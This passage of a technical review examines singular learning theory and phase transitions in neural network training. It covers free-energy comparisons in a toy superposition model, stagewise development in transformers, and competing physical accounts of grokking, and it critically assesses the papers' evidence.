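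With $n$ examples, the posterior penalises weights heavily once their loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$. A region whose lowest loss is $L$ therefore receives a probability of about $e^{-nL}\, n^{-\lambda}$, apart from a constant factor. The negative logarithm is the region's free energy,

$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n + c.$$

The term $nL$ measures the fit, and $\lambda \ln n$ is the price of needing precise weights. (Watanabe's full formula has a further term in $\ln \ln n$, which Chen and colleagues absorb into $c$.)

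For these two polygons, $\lambda$ is half the number of independent parameter directions that change the loss. Rotating the pentagon leaves the loss unchanged, and so does a small change to the missing feature's two weights and bias, as long as its output stays at zero. That makes four flat directions out of 18, so $\lambda = 14/2 = 7$. The hexagon uses every weight, and its only flat direction is rotation, so $\lambda = 17/2 = 8.5$.

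### From pentagon to hexagon

The hexagon has the lower loss and the higher $\lambda$. Because $n$ grows faster than $\ln n$, the pentagon has the lower free energy when data are scarce and the hexagon when they are plentiful. With the losses that Chen and colleagues give, 0.06874 and 0.04819, and ignoring the constants, the two are equal when

$$0.02055\, n = 1.5 \ln n.$$

This requires $n/\ln n \approx 73$, so $n \approx 445$.

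Chen and colleagues report a critical size of 601 rather than 445. The difference comes from the constant $c$, for which they use the prior, the distribution over weights before any data. Their prior is a bell curve centred on zero, so it penalises the hexagon's longer arrows and larger biases. This adds 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy relative to the pentagon's, which moves the crossing to 601.

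The probability model in the paper has a factor of $\frac{1}{2}$ in front of the squared error, but the losses of 0.06874 and 0.04819 are plain squared errors. If the posterior follows the stated model, $nL$ should be half as large, and the crossing would be at about 1,010 examples without the constant and 1,320 with it.

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior at many values of $n$, with ten data sets for each, and sorted the samples by shape. The most common shape changed from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 examples, which agrees well with 601. It could also agree with the version with the factor of $\frac{1}{2}$, if the constants they left out favour the hexagon by about 6. That is possible, because those constants include the curvature of the loss in the three extra directions that the hexagon constrains, and they say that the constant terms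 are not well understood. The sampling is therefore good evidence that the posterior switches, but weaker evidence that the formula can predict where.

Versions of the model with fewer features behave as the theory predicts. With four features, the square has zero loss, so no other configuration can overtake it, and it dominated the samples at every $n$. With five, the posterior switched from the square to the pentagon as $n$ increased.

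The sampling has limits with both small and large datasets. Below about 400 examples, the posterior is so spread out that many samples resemble no particular polygon. At 4,000 examples, the hexagon should hold nearly all the probability, but most of the sampling chains started near a pentagon with a positive sixth bias and rarely left, which is metastability of the kind seen in the binary perceptron.

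### How sharp the exchange is

The logarithm of the odds between hexagon and pentagon changes steadily as data are added. Write $\Delta\lambda$ for the difference in $\lambda$ and $n_c$ for the critical size. If the constants are ignored, each unit of $\ln n$ near the crossing changes the log-odds by

$$\Delta\lambda\,(\ln n_c - 1).$$

For $\Delta\lambda = 1.5$ and $n_c = 445$, this rate is 7.6. To see how the exchange would sharpen, suppose that the two losses were closer together, so that the crossing came later:

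| critical size $n_c$ | change in log-odds per unit of $\ln n$ | factor in $n$ that takes the hexagon from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 445 | 7.6 | 1.83 |
| 10,000 | 12.3 | 1.44 |
| $10^6$ | 19.2 | 1.26 |
| $10^{12}$ | 39.9 | 1.12 |

The exchange sharpens only logarithmically. Halving its width on a logarithmic axis requires roughly squaring the critical size, whereas quadrupling the number of spins is enough to halve the width in the all-to-all magnet.

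Chance differences between data sets blur the transition further. In a set of 600 examples, each feature appears about 100 times, give or take nine, and its strengths vary too. By a rough calculation with the plain squared error, this variation changes the difference in $nL$ between the two polygons by about 4 in either direction, which can move the crossing for a single data set by some 200 examples.

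This transition has the mechanism of a first-order phase transition, since two minima of a free energy exchange rank. But a phase transition in the strict sense also requires a quantity that goes to infinity. Here $n$ is the control parameter, so it cannot be that quantity, and the network has a fixed size. For this network, the share of hexagons rises along a smooth curve that cannot be made steeper. The table describes a limit in which the curve would become a jump, but reaching that limit means changing the task so that the losses of the two solutions approach each other.

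A larger network could also make the exchange sharper. If the differences in loss and in $\lambda$ both became 100 times larger, the critical size would stay at 445 and the exchange would be 100 times sharper. This requires all the weights involved to switch together. A hundred separate copies of the toy model would also have 100 times the total difference in $\lambda$, but each copy would switch independently, so the share of hexagons among them would rise as gradually as before. In the binary perceptron, the weights do switch together, because every example constrains all of them at once. Nobody has shown such collective switching in the toy model, and Chen and colleagues' experiments use at most six features in two dimensions.

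### The same polygons during training

Chen and colleagues also trained the six-feature network by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples at each step. They used 1,000 examples and started each run with the arrows close to one of various squares. Most of the 30 runs stayed at one plateau. In the others, the loss dropped suddenly from one plateau to another, and each plateau matched a known critical point. In a typical run with a drop, the arrows form a square until a fifth arrow grows and they form a pentagon.

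Chen and colleagues call such an event a dynamical transition, meaning that the weights are near one critical point at some time and near another later, without coming near any others in between. At intervals they also estimated $\lambda$, a measure of complexity, by letting the weights move randomly around their current values and measuring how much the loss rose. Each drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimate, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

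As data are added, the posterior moves in the same direction, from high loss and low $\lambda$ to low loss and high $\lambda$. But during training the data set is fixed, so the posterior is too, and at 1,000 examples the sampled posterior consists mostly of hexagons. The network passes through squares and pentagons because of where it starts and which way the loss slopes, even though the posterior favours neither shape at this sample size. No run moved from pentagon to hexagon, the transition that the sampling shows most clearly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a high barrier or a long distance between two regions can prevent a transition during training that occurs in the posterior.

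Some advocates of singular learning theory concede that "phase transition" is not strictly the right term for a transition during training. The loss surface stays fixed while the weights move across it, so only the network's phase changes. Similarly, a magnet relaxing at constant temperature changes state while its energy landscape stays fixed.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

The two kinds of transition could still be related. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that for every dynamical transition between two states, there is a sample size at which the posterior probability of one state overtakes that of the other. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. They don't claim the converse, since the step from pentagon to hexagon is a counterexample.

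The free energy formula provides a way to test this. Training lowers the loss. If it also raises $\lambda$, the earlier and later states have equal free energy at some $n$. If $\lambda$ falls, the later state has lower free energy at every $n$, ignoring the constants. Chen and colleagues observed eight kinds of step in training, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose in all of them. When they included the constants, their analysis supported an antecedent for six. It was inconclusive for the other two, whose antecedents would occur at sample sizes too small for the formula to be reliable.

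The test is easy to pass in this model. Representing another feature lowers the loss and also constrains more weights, so polygons with lower loss tend to have higher $\lambda$. On almost any downhill path from one polygon to another, the loss would fall in steps while $\lambda$ rose in steps. The order of the steps provides a stricter test. If a run visits polygons in the order in which the posterior would, each step should reduce the loss by less per unit of $\lambda$ than the step before. The step from square to pentagon reduces the loss by about 0.018 per unit, and the next observed step, in which the pentagon's sixth bias becomes positive, reduces it by 0.005 per unit.

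That last step also shows that an antecedent can involve only states with almost no posterior probability. A positive sixth bias makes the network output a constant 1/12 for the missing feature, which lowers the loss to 0.0618 and raises $\lambda$ to 8.5. With the values in the paper, the altered pentagon becomes more probable than the plain one at about 1,600 examples. By then the hexagon, with the same $\lambda$ and a much lower loss, is more than 100 million times as probable as either. An antecedent exists because the two pentagons exchange rank, but the posterior as a whole never moves from one to the other. Chen and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing local transitions, in which any two states swap rank, from global ones, in which the leading state changes. Only a global transition would be visible in the behaviour of a network drawn at random from the posterior.

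### A request for clearer terms

Later in 2023, some of the same researchers announced a programme to look for phase transitions in larger networks, and wrote that it was already established that such transitions occur in training. A commenter on the announcement asked whether this was true of any network that is not a toy. The commenter argued that many realistic networks have S-shaped loss curves, but that none was known to have a phase transition in the physicist's sense. The formation of induction heads, for example, probably reflects several components that become useful together, with no change in the minima of anything like an energy.

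One of the researchers answered that the Bayesian transition is a first-order transition in the sense of statistical physics, once the posterior is read as a distribution over states, while the dynamical transition belongs to the theory of dynamical systems. The researcher argued that singular learning theory connects them, because for large $n$ the only real obstacle to a dynamical transition having a Bayesian antecedent is that $\lambda$ might not increase, and researchers can estimate $\lambda$ in large networks. The researcher conceded that nobody had established Bayesian transitions in realistic networks, but was reasonably confident that they exist.

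The commenter then asked authors to say whether they mean an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise, including when they cite transitions reported by others.

The reply draws a sound distinction but offers an incomplete criterion. The free energy formula assumes that each region has its lowest point in its interior. No region around a saddle does, because the loss decreases in some direction away from a saddle. Comparing two values of $\lambda$ is therefore not enough for networks that jump from saddle to saddle. An exchange at some sample size also does not explain why a drop occurs at a particular training step. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 interview, Murfet, a co-author of the toy-model paper, describes the move from Bayesian learning to gradient descent as "not a theoretically justified step" and treats it as a prediction to check by experiment.

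### Stages in transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) carried out the main check in larger networks in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, and a smaller transformer that had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They estimated $\lambda$ throughout training and marked a boundary wherever the smoothed estimate levelled off, which divided each run into five stages.

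They then looked for changes in what the networks did. In the first stage, up to step 900, the language model learned which token tends to follow which. In the second, up to step 6,500, it learned common short phrases. Previous-token heads developed in the third stage, and induction heads developed in the fourth, which ended at step 17,000. They found nothing notable in the fifth. Most of the stage boundaries are hard to see in the loss curve, so the estimate of $\lambda$ can reveal changes that the curve obscures, even if researchers don't know in advance what to look for.

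Hoogland and colleagues write of "developmental stages" and call the link to Bayesian learning an analogy. They plot their results against training time, and they don't take a limit or test whether the boundaries between stages sharpen in larger networks. They also estimate $\lambda$ at points that are not minima of the loss, where its definition does not strictly hold. Murfet says in the interview that changes in the estimate are more trustworthy than its absolute value, because researchers have been able to check its accuracy at scale only in linear networks.

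Stages in which $\lambda$ falls are a problem for the antecedent hypothesis. In the language model, $\lambda$ falls during the third stage, when previous-token heads develop. In the other transformer, it falls during two stages while performance on typical inputs continues to improve. By the free energy formula, a state with lower loss and lower $\lambda$ should be preferred at every sample size, so these stages have no antecedent of the kind found in the toy model. Hoogland and colleagues say that explaining such stages is an open problem for current theories of how networks develop.

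Murfet also suggests that very large models have smooth loss curves because they learn many things at once. While one part of the model is on a plateau, others are still improving, so the total loss never levels off. Transitions might then be confined to particular parts of the network or particular kinds of text. To look for them, his group estimates $\lambda$ for one attention head at a time with all the other weights frozen. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a smooth loss curve no longer counts against it. The evidence would have to come from the estimates for separate parts, and ideally from how those estimates change as the network grows.

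### Free energy and the timing of grokking

If free energy governs training, it might also predict how long a transition takes. In late 2025, Lakkapragada's *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested this on grokking, in which a network starts to answer unseen examples correctly only after a delay. The hypothesis, borrowed from the theory of chemical reaction rates, was that the delay depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the memorising network and the generalising one.

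Of 500 small networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 grokked. The fitted line had the slope Lakkapragada expected, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in waiting times. In a second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect a transition in the loss curve, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

The weak result is not surprising, because in chemistry the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states and is not determined by the difference between them. In the binary perceptron, for example, moving between two equally deep valleys can take a very long time. As the next step, Lakkapragada names a method for estimating such barriers.

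In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) explicitly decline to treat sample size as a stand-in for training time. They use singular learning theory to determine which solution the posterior favors for a fixed data set, and experiments to find when gradient descent moves from one solution to the other.

In their experiments, also on addition modulo 53, the estimate of $\lambda$ rises to a peak and then declines as the network starts to generalise, while its accuracy on the training examples barely changes. This is the reverse of the opposing staircases. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ has the lower free energy, and its advantage grows with $n$. On this account, the generalising solution is already favoured while the network is still memorising, and the delay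 is the time gradient descent takes to reach it. This would make the change more like supercooled water freezing after a delay at a constant temperature than like water being cooled through its freezing point.

The ranking of the two solutions rests more on these measurements than on the formulas that Cullen and colleagues derive. For a network with $K$ hidden units that adds modulo $p$, they calculate that $\lambda$ is at most $\frac{1}{2}pK$ for the memorising solution and, in the generic case, $\frac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$ for the generalising one. With the values from their main experiment, $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, these are about 27,000 and 81,000, the reverse of the measured ranking. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen. Cullen and colleagues also note that $\lambda$ is proportionally smaller for a solution that uses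 fewer distinct hidden units. The generalising network would have to use only about a third of its units to fall below the memorising bound, but they did not measure how many it uses.

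## Grokking: a calculated transition and a finite-size test

Singular learning theory can suggest which solution the data favour during grokking, or delayed generalisation. Some physicists make the stronger claim that grokking is a phase transition in the strict sense. One group has calculated a transition in a stated limit, and another has measured how the change depends on system size. Other researchers argue that grokking is only slow relaxation.

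*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect in networks trained on small, artificially generated data sets. The standard task is addition modulo a prime $p$. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$, and must give the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. For $p = 113$ there are 12,769 pairs. The network trains on some of them and soon gets all of these right, but does no better than guessing on the rest. Much later, with no change in the data or the settings, it begins to get the unseen pairs right. Power and colleagues also found that this takes more optimisation when the training set is smaller.

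A claim about grokking can therefore be about either the moment in a training run when test accuracy jumps or the amount of data below which networks do not generalise, and the evidence for these two kinds of claim differs.

### Gradual change before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs for $p = 113$. After about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

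The trained network turns addition into rotation. For a few whole numbers $k$, the frequencies, it represents $a$ by the sine and cosine of $2\pi k a/113$. It does the same for $b$, combines the two with trigonometric identities, and gives each candidate answer $c$ a score close to a weighted sum of

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

At the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. The most closely examined network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the wrong ones. With $k = 14$ alone, the correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.6.

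Knowing the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could define progress measures, quantities that change steadily before the behaviour does. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Training then divides into three periods:

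| epochs | what the measures do | interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | training loss and excluded loss fall, test loss stays high | memorisation |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, training and test loss stay flat | the rotation mechanism forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | test loss drops, the weights shrink quickly | weight decay removes the memorised solution |

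The mechanism is therefore mostly in place before the test loss drops. Until the last period, the remains of the memorised solution degrade the network's answers to unseen pairs.

This is good evidence that a jump in test accuracy need not reflect a jump inside the network. But it provides no warning, since researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Nanda and colleagues say they lack a general notion of criticality that would predict when the change will come. They also found that with enough data the delay disappears, and training and test loss fall sharply together. The sharp fall and the delay are thus separate features, so an explanation of one may not explain the other.

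Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. A theorem fits this observation. If the weight decay has a small strength $\lambda$, training first converges quickly to weights where the unpenalised loss is flat, then drifts along the set of such weights towards smaller ones over a time of order $1/\lambda$. Halving $\lambda$ therefore roughly doubles the delay. The drift is continuous when time is measured in units of $1/\lambda$, so the small-$\lambda$ limit explains a long plateau but does not by itself produce a jump at the end.

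### A transition in single neurons

Rubin and colleagues put the amount of data, the noise or the width on the horizontal axis. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) analyse a student network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons and $d$ random inputs. Its output is $\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{erf}(w_i\cdot x)$. The teacher depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, $h = w^*\cdot x$, where $w^*$ has length 1:

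$$y = h + \epsilon\,(h^3 - 3h).$$

The linear part is easy to learn and the cubic part is hard. The order parameter is the overlap $\Phi = w\cdot w^*$ between the weights of one hidden neuron and those of the teacher. Training uses Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent, and continues until the weights reach equilibrium.

In a very wide network, each neuron depends on the others only through the error that the whole network still makes. Before the transition this error has the form $b\,h + c\,(h^3-3h)$. The probability that a neuron has overlap $\Phi$ is proportional to $e^{-d\,\hat S(\Phi)}$, where

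$$\hat S(\Phi) = \frac{\Phi^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{\Phi^2}{D}\left(b - \frac{2c\,\Phi^2}{D}\right)^2, \qquad D = 1 + 2(\sigma_w^2 + \Phi^2).$$

The first term is the cost of moving a neuron's weights away from their usual values. The second is the gain from reducing the error. Its strength depends on the "effective interaction",

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the noise, and $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ set the typical sizes of the first- and second-layer weights. More data, less noise or a narrower network all raise $u$, so any of the three can drive the transition.

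The limit takes $d$, $N$ and $n$ to infinity together, with the width growing as the square of the input dimension, and adjusts the noise and the second-layer weights to keep $u$ fixed. The function $\hat S$ keeps its shape while its multiplier $d$ grows, so the probability concentrates at the lowest points of $\hat S$, as it does at those of the magnet's free energy.

For $\epsilon = -0.3$, Rubin and colleagues find that new minima tie with the old one at $u \approx 30.2$. With the cubic part still unlearned ($c = -0.3$) and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.5$, as in their experiment, a tie at this value requires $b \approx 0.295$. The formula then gives:

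| overlap $\Phi$ | cost | gain | cost minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.150 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.000 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.048 |

There is one minimum at zero and two new ones near ±0.7, which Rubin and colleagues describe as roughly at ±1. A neuron at either new minimum has learned the teacher's direction. This is a first-order transition in the strict sense, because a separate minimum becomes the lowest and the change becomes singular as $d$ goes to infinity.

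From here, the network behaves differently from the binary perceptron. The network's error makes the outer valleys attractive, and neurons that move there reduce that error. If all the neurons moved at once, the outer valleys would no longer be attractive. Instead, over a range of $u$ above the critical value, just enough neurons move to keep the valleys tied. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to vapour in a shrinking container, where droplets form gradually and coexist with the remaining vapour. A neuron's overlap jumps when it switches, but the share of neurons that have switched grows from zero, so the whole network's error changes slope at the transition instead of jumping.

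To test the theory, they trained 200 networks at each of four scales, with widths from about 90 to 1,400 and input dimensions from about 50 to 210. With their settings, $u = 30.2$ corresponds to a noise strength of $\sigma^2 = 0.18$. The networks begin to learn the cubic part at about this noise strength, and the onset becomes sharper at larger scales. These measurements support the calculated limit, although the input dimension spans only a factor of four.

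### Modular addition with the whole table

Rubin and colleagues apply the same method to addition modulo a prime $P$, for a network whose hidden neurons square their inputs. The symmetries of the task separate the problem into independent frequencies. For each one, let $\Phi$ now be the squared size of a neuron's weights at that frequency. Its negative log-probability, divided by $P$, is

$$\hat S(\Phi) = \Phi - u\,a^2\,\Phi^2 + \frac{\gamma}{3}\Phi^3, \qquad u = \frac{2\sigma_a^2P^2}{N\sigma^4},$$

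where $|a|$ is the share of the target that the network still gets wrong. With $\Phi = m^2$, this is the standard polynomial for a first-order transition. The cubic term comes from an extra penalty on large weights, which they chose because it keeps the calculation simple. More natural penalties gave similar results in an approximate treatment.

The valleys are equally deep when $u a^2 = \sqrt{4\gamma/3}$. They stay equally deep throughout the mixed phase, and $u$ is proportional to $1/\sigma^4$, so the remaining error $|a|$ must fall roughly in proportion to $\sigma^2$. The numerical solution for $P = 401$ agrees, with $|a|$ falling from 1 to about 0.7 as $\sigma^2$ falls from 0.227 to 0.175. Rubin and colleagues take this 30 per cent reduction as a manifestation of grokking.

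It is an unusual kind of grokking because the network trains on every pair in the table, so training error and test error are the same. The cubic example has a similar limitation. Its main approximation replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, and Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this "washes out the generalization phenomena associated with Grokking". On the poor side of their transition, a network gets training and test examples equally wrong, whereas a grokking network on its plateau gets the training examples right.

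The theory also treats grokking as an equilibrium phenomenon and has no time variable. It can be used to predict which features a network should have after unlimited training with given data, noise and width, but not how long a particular network will take to acquire them.

Rubin and colleagues answer the first objection with an experiment on finite data. They trained 50 networks on 600 examples for 7 million epochs, with $\epsilon = -1.2$, at widths of 2,800, 1,400 and 700. Narrowing the network from 2,800 to 700 multiplies $u$ by four. The outer valleys appeared as the width fell, and at width 700 the test loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply. The valleys and the delay can occur in the same network, but the experiment does not show that crossing the hump between the valleys causes the delay. In the tabulated example the hump is $0.010\,d$ high, or 1.5 for $d = 150$,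 so a neuron is about a fifth as likely to be at the top as at the bottom of either valley. A hump that low would hardly slow the neuron's crossing, though the hump may be higher for $\epsilon = -1.2$.

### The prime as the size of the system

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, start from experiments instead. They write that their claim of a phase transition would have failed if the change had not sharpened with size, if the curves had crossed at a steadily drifting point, or if the fluctuations had levelled off.

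They use the prime $p$ as the system size and the fraction $f$ of the $p^2$ pairs used for training as the control parameter. They argue that varying the width or the number of layers would compare different kinds of model, whereas increasing $p$ gives larger tasks of the same family and keeps the network fixed. The network is a two-layer transformer of width 128, which they train for up to 40,000 steps.

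For the order parameter they look inside the network. They feed it unseen pairs, record the activations just before the output, and compute how the variance of these activations divides among 128 independent directions. With $p_j$ as the share of the $j$-th largest direction, the spectral head-tail contrast is

$$m = \ln\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{5}p_j}{\sum_{j=6}^{128}p_j}.$$

$m$ is 0 when the top five directions hold half the variance, 2.2 when they hold 90 per cent and 4.6 when they hold 99 per cent. A network that has learned a few frequencies concentrates its variance in a few directions, so $m$ should be larger after grokking. Unlike the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues, $m$ can be computed without knowing which frequencies the network uses.

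The coarse sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions, with 50 random starts per combination. That made 6,500 runs for addition alone. The dense sweep covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions between 0.36 and 0.46, again with 50 starts per combination.

| | coarse sweep | dense sweep |
|---|---|---|
| training fraction where the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
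| spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of a power law | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Binder minimum, extrapolated to infinite $p$ | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |
| two-peaked distributions near the crossing | – | none |

As $p$ increased, $m$ rose more steeply with $f$, and the peak of the fluctuations across random starts kept growing. The Binder cumulant curves crossed near a common fraction, with no significant drift within either sweep. To decide whether the peak would keep growing, Bi and colleagues fitted two curves to it: a power law, as expected for a transition, and a curve that levels off, $a(1 - e^{-bp})$, as expected for a crossover. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines a fit's errors with a penalty for each adjustable number. Both curves have two such numbers, so their AIC scores differ only because of their errors.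 If each prime supplies one point, the differences in AIC mean that the levelling curve's squared errors were about 2.4 times as large as the power law's in the coarse sweep and 16 times as large in the dense one.

Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results on the coarse grid. Bi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is organised like a transition and that a smooth crossover describes it poorly. They leave open whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

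### What the crossings and fluctuations can establish

This is the most careful finite-size study of grokking so far, and the sharpening is visible in the raw curves. How much we can conclude from it depends mostly on the choice of $m$, the fluctuations and $p$.

Unlike the magnetisation, $m$ has no symmetry around zero, which is simply the point where the top five directions hold half the variance. If $m$ varies only slightly around a positive mean, the Binder cumulant is close to

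$$U \approx \frac{2}{3} - \frac{4}{3}\left(\frac{\text{spread of } m}{\text{mean of } m}\right)^2.$$

A crossing then means that networks at two values of $p$ have the same relative spread, which depends on where the zero of $m$ is set. Comparing the two groups of directions by average share instead of total share would measure the same concentration but add 3.2 to every value of $m$. For a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.6, this shift would raise $U$ from 0.56 to 0.65, and it could also move the crossings.

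Bi and colleagues recognise that $m$ lacks the magnet's symmetry, but argue that moment ratios still cross at a transition if the observable follows a finite-size scaling form. That is correct, but their data do not establish that $m$ follows such a form. Their estimates of $1/\nu$, the exponent that sets how fast the change sharpens with size, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on the pair of sizes used. Between $p = 53$ and $p = 397$, an exponent of 0.5 would make the change about 2.7 times as sharp, while an exponent of 3.0 would make it about 420 times as sharp.

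The common crossing point also depends on which crossings are included. Bi and colleagues kept only those on a "dominant branch", which put the crossing for addition at 0.390 in the coarse sweep. An earlier summary of the same sweep, without that selection, put it at 0.411. The dense sweep gave 0.418, and the difference from 0.390 is larger than the spread within the dense sweep. This difference may come from the coarse grid, which has no fractions between 0.35 and 0.40, or from a slow drift as $p$ increases.

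Bi and colleagues' comparison of growth curves is narrower than the AIC differences suggest. The levelling curve can grow at most in proportion to $p$. If a crossover's fluctuations grew faster than that at first and levelled off beyond $p = 397$, the power law would still fit better than the levelling curve. Bi and colleagues describe the comparison as a test against a simple saturating alternative, not against every possible crossover. This matters because the primes span less than a factor of eight.

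For a magnet, physicists measure fluctuations by multiplying the variance of the magnetisation by the number of spins. Bi and colleagues instead multiply the variance across random starts by the number of starts, which is always 50. As they say, this constant factor does not affect whether the peak grows or levels off. But without a factor that grows with the system, a true transition would look different. As the system grows, the bare variance shrinks at the magnet's critical point and approaches a constant at a first-order transition between two fixed values of $m$. The bare variance can grow steadily only if the range of $m$ keeps widening, which a transition does not imply.

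All the starts for a given $p$ and $f$ also share one division of the pairs into training and test sets. Bi and colleagues did this to isolate the effect of the random start and of training. As a result, the curves do not show how much the outcome depends on which pairs are in the training set.

### A growing task in a network of fixed width

The width of 128 raises a harder problem. At the crossing, the training set has about 1,100 pairs for $p = 53$ and 66,000 for $p = 397$. Counting the weights in the layers that Bi and colleagues describe gives roughly 370 weights per training pair at $p = 53$ and seven or eight at $p = 397$. If $p$ went to infinity at fixed width, the number of weights would grow in proportion to $p$, but the number of pairs would grow in proportion to $p^2$. Eventually the network could not memorise its training set, so the memorising phase would disappear in the limit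 that is supposed to sharpen its boundary with the other phase.

Bi and colleagues anticipate part of this. They say that the task and the network's capacity would compete if $p$ were far beyond the present range, and that their claim is about finite sizes, not a theorem about the limit. They take the orderly crossings as a sign that the range they used is safe. However, nine of the 13 coarse primes are smaller than the network's width of 128, while all six dense ones are larger. The network can give every number its own perpendicular direction only for the smaller primes. The generalising solution needs just a few frequencies and should be unaffected, but the memorising solution may change when $p$ exceeds the width. In Rubin and colleagues' limit for modular addition, the width grows as the fourth power of the prime. Increasing width and $p$ together would be a stricter test of whether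 the crossing survives.

The evidence on the order of the transition is also mixed. A negative Binder cumulant can signal a first-order transition. For example, if one run in five has a large $m$ and the others are near zero, $U = -0.67$. In the study, that value comes from a straight-line extrapolation to infinite $p$ from primes of at most 397, and the minimum of $U$ was negative only for the two largest primes. At those primes, the histograms of $m$ near the crossing have a single peak. One of the two tests for a second peak requires a gap with a balanced number of runs on each side, so it could miss a mixture in which one run in five has a large $m$. With 50 runs, the histograms are weak evidence against a second peak, and Bi and colleagues reasonably leave the order unresolved.

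### An exponent that changes during training

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, also uses several network sizes, but to measure how cascades of gradient changes grow with network size. The networks have 20 to 500 hidden units and learn XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. At each step, a diffusion process passes part of every large gradient to its neighbours in an artificial graph, which can set off a cascade of further changes. The size of the largest cascade grows as $N^D$, where $N$ is the number of weights. Wang finds $D \approx 0.90$ before the networks learn the task and $D \approx 1.20$ afterwards, and concludes that grokking is a phase transition.

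XOR has only four input patterns, and the networks train on all of them. Wang acknowledges that this makes the event an abrupt learning transition without delayed generalisation, and cites a companion study that found the same change of exponent in modular addition with separate test data. A larger problem is that each value of the exponent $D$ comes from a fit across all eight network sizes, so the fits cannot show whether the change in $D$ sharpens as the networks grow. Wang describes the change in $D$ as continuous.

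Cascade size also cannot keep growing as $N^{1.20}$, or with any exponent above 1, in arbitrarily large networks. A cascade stops after at most 20 rounds and changes each weight at most once per round, so its size cannot exceed $20N$. The measurements may well show that gradients become more correlated as a network learns, but this is not evidence of a singularity.

### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

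In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) reject the transition altogether. A liquid that cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves becomes a glass, which is disordered and out of equilibrium and then changes extremely slowly. Zhang and colleagues propose that memorisation is the rapid cooling and generalisation is the slow relaxation. On this account, the memorising network is neither a stable phase nor a metastable one.

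Their evidence is a map of the entropy, here the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy. They used a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs for $p = 67$. An ordinary sampler would spend nearly all its time in the largest regions, so theirs keeps a running estimate of the entropy and moves away from regions it has already visited. For $x+y$ and $x^2+y$, both of which the network groks, the entropy at low training loss does not dip between memorisation and generalisation. For $x^3+xy^2+y$, which the network cannot learn, even the states of highest entropy fail to generalise.

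The argument against a barrier holds for the map's two coordinates, loss and accuracy, because at any temperature the free energy never rises along a path where the loss stays constant and the entropy never falls. But the map gives only the total volume of weights at each combination of the two. It does not show that the weights in one cell connect easily to those in the next, so a narrow passage between two large regions would not appear on it.

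*How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes such a passage. In this account, the weights that fit the training data perfectly form a surface with narrow ravines and wide valleys, and training wanders until it finds a wide valley. The obstacle is a shortage of routes rather than a rise in energy, as in some chemical reactions. The entropy of the starting region decreases in proportion to the number of examples, while the free energy of the transition region hardly changes. More data therefore reduces the obstacle, which agrees with the longer delays that Power and colleagues saw in smaller data sets. The wandering may also explain why grokking can take about a million steps when memorisation takes a thousand, because a random walk needs the square of the number of steps that a direct path of the same length needs.

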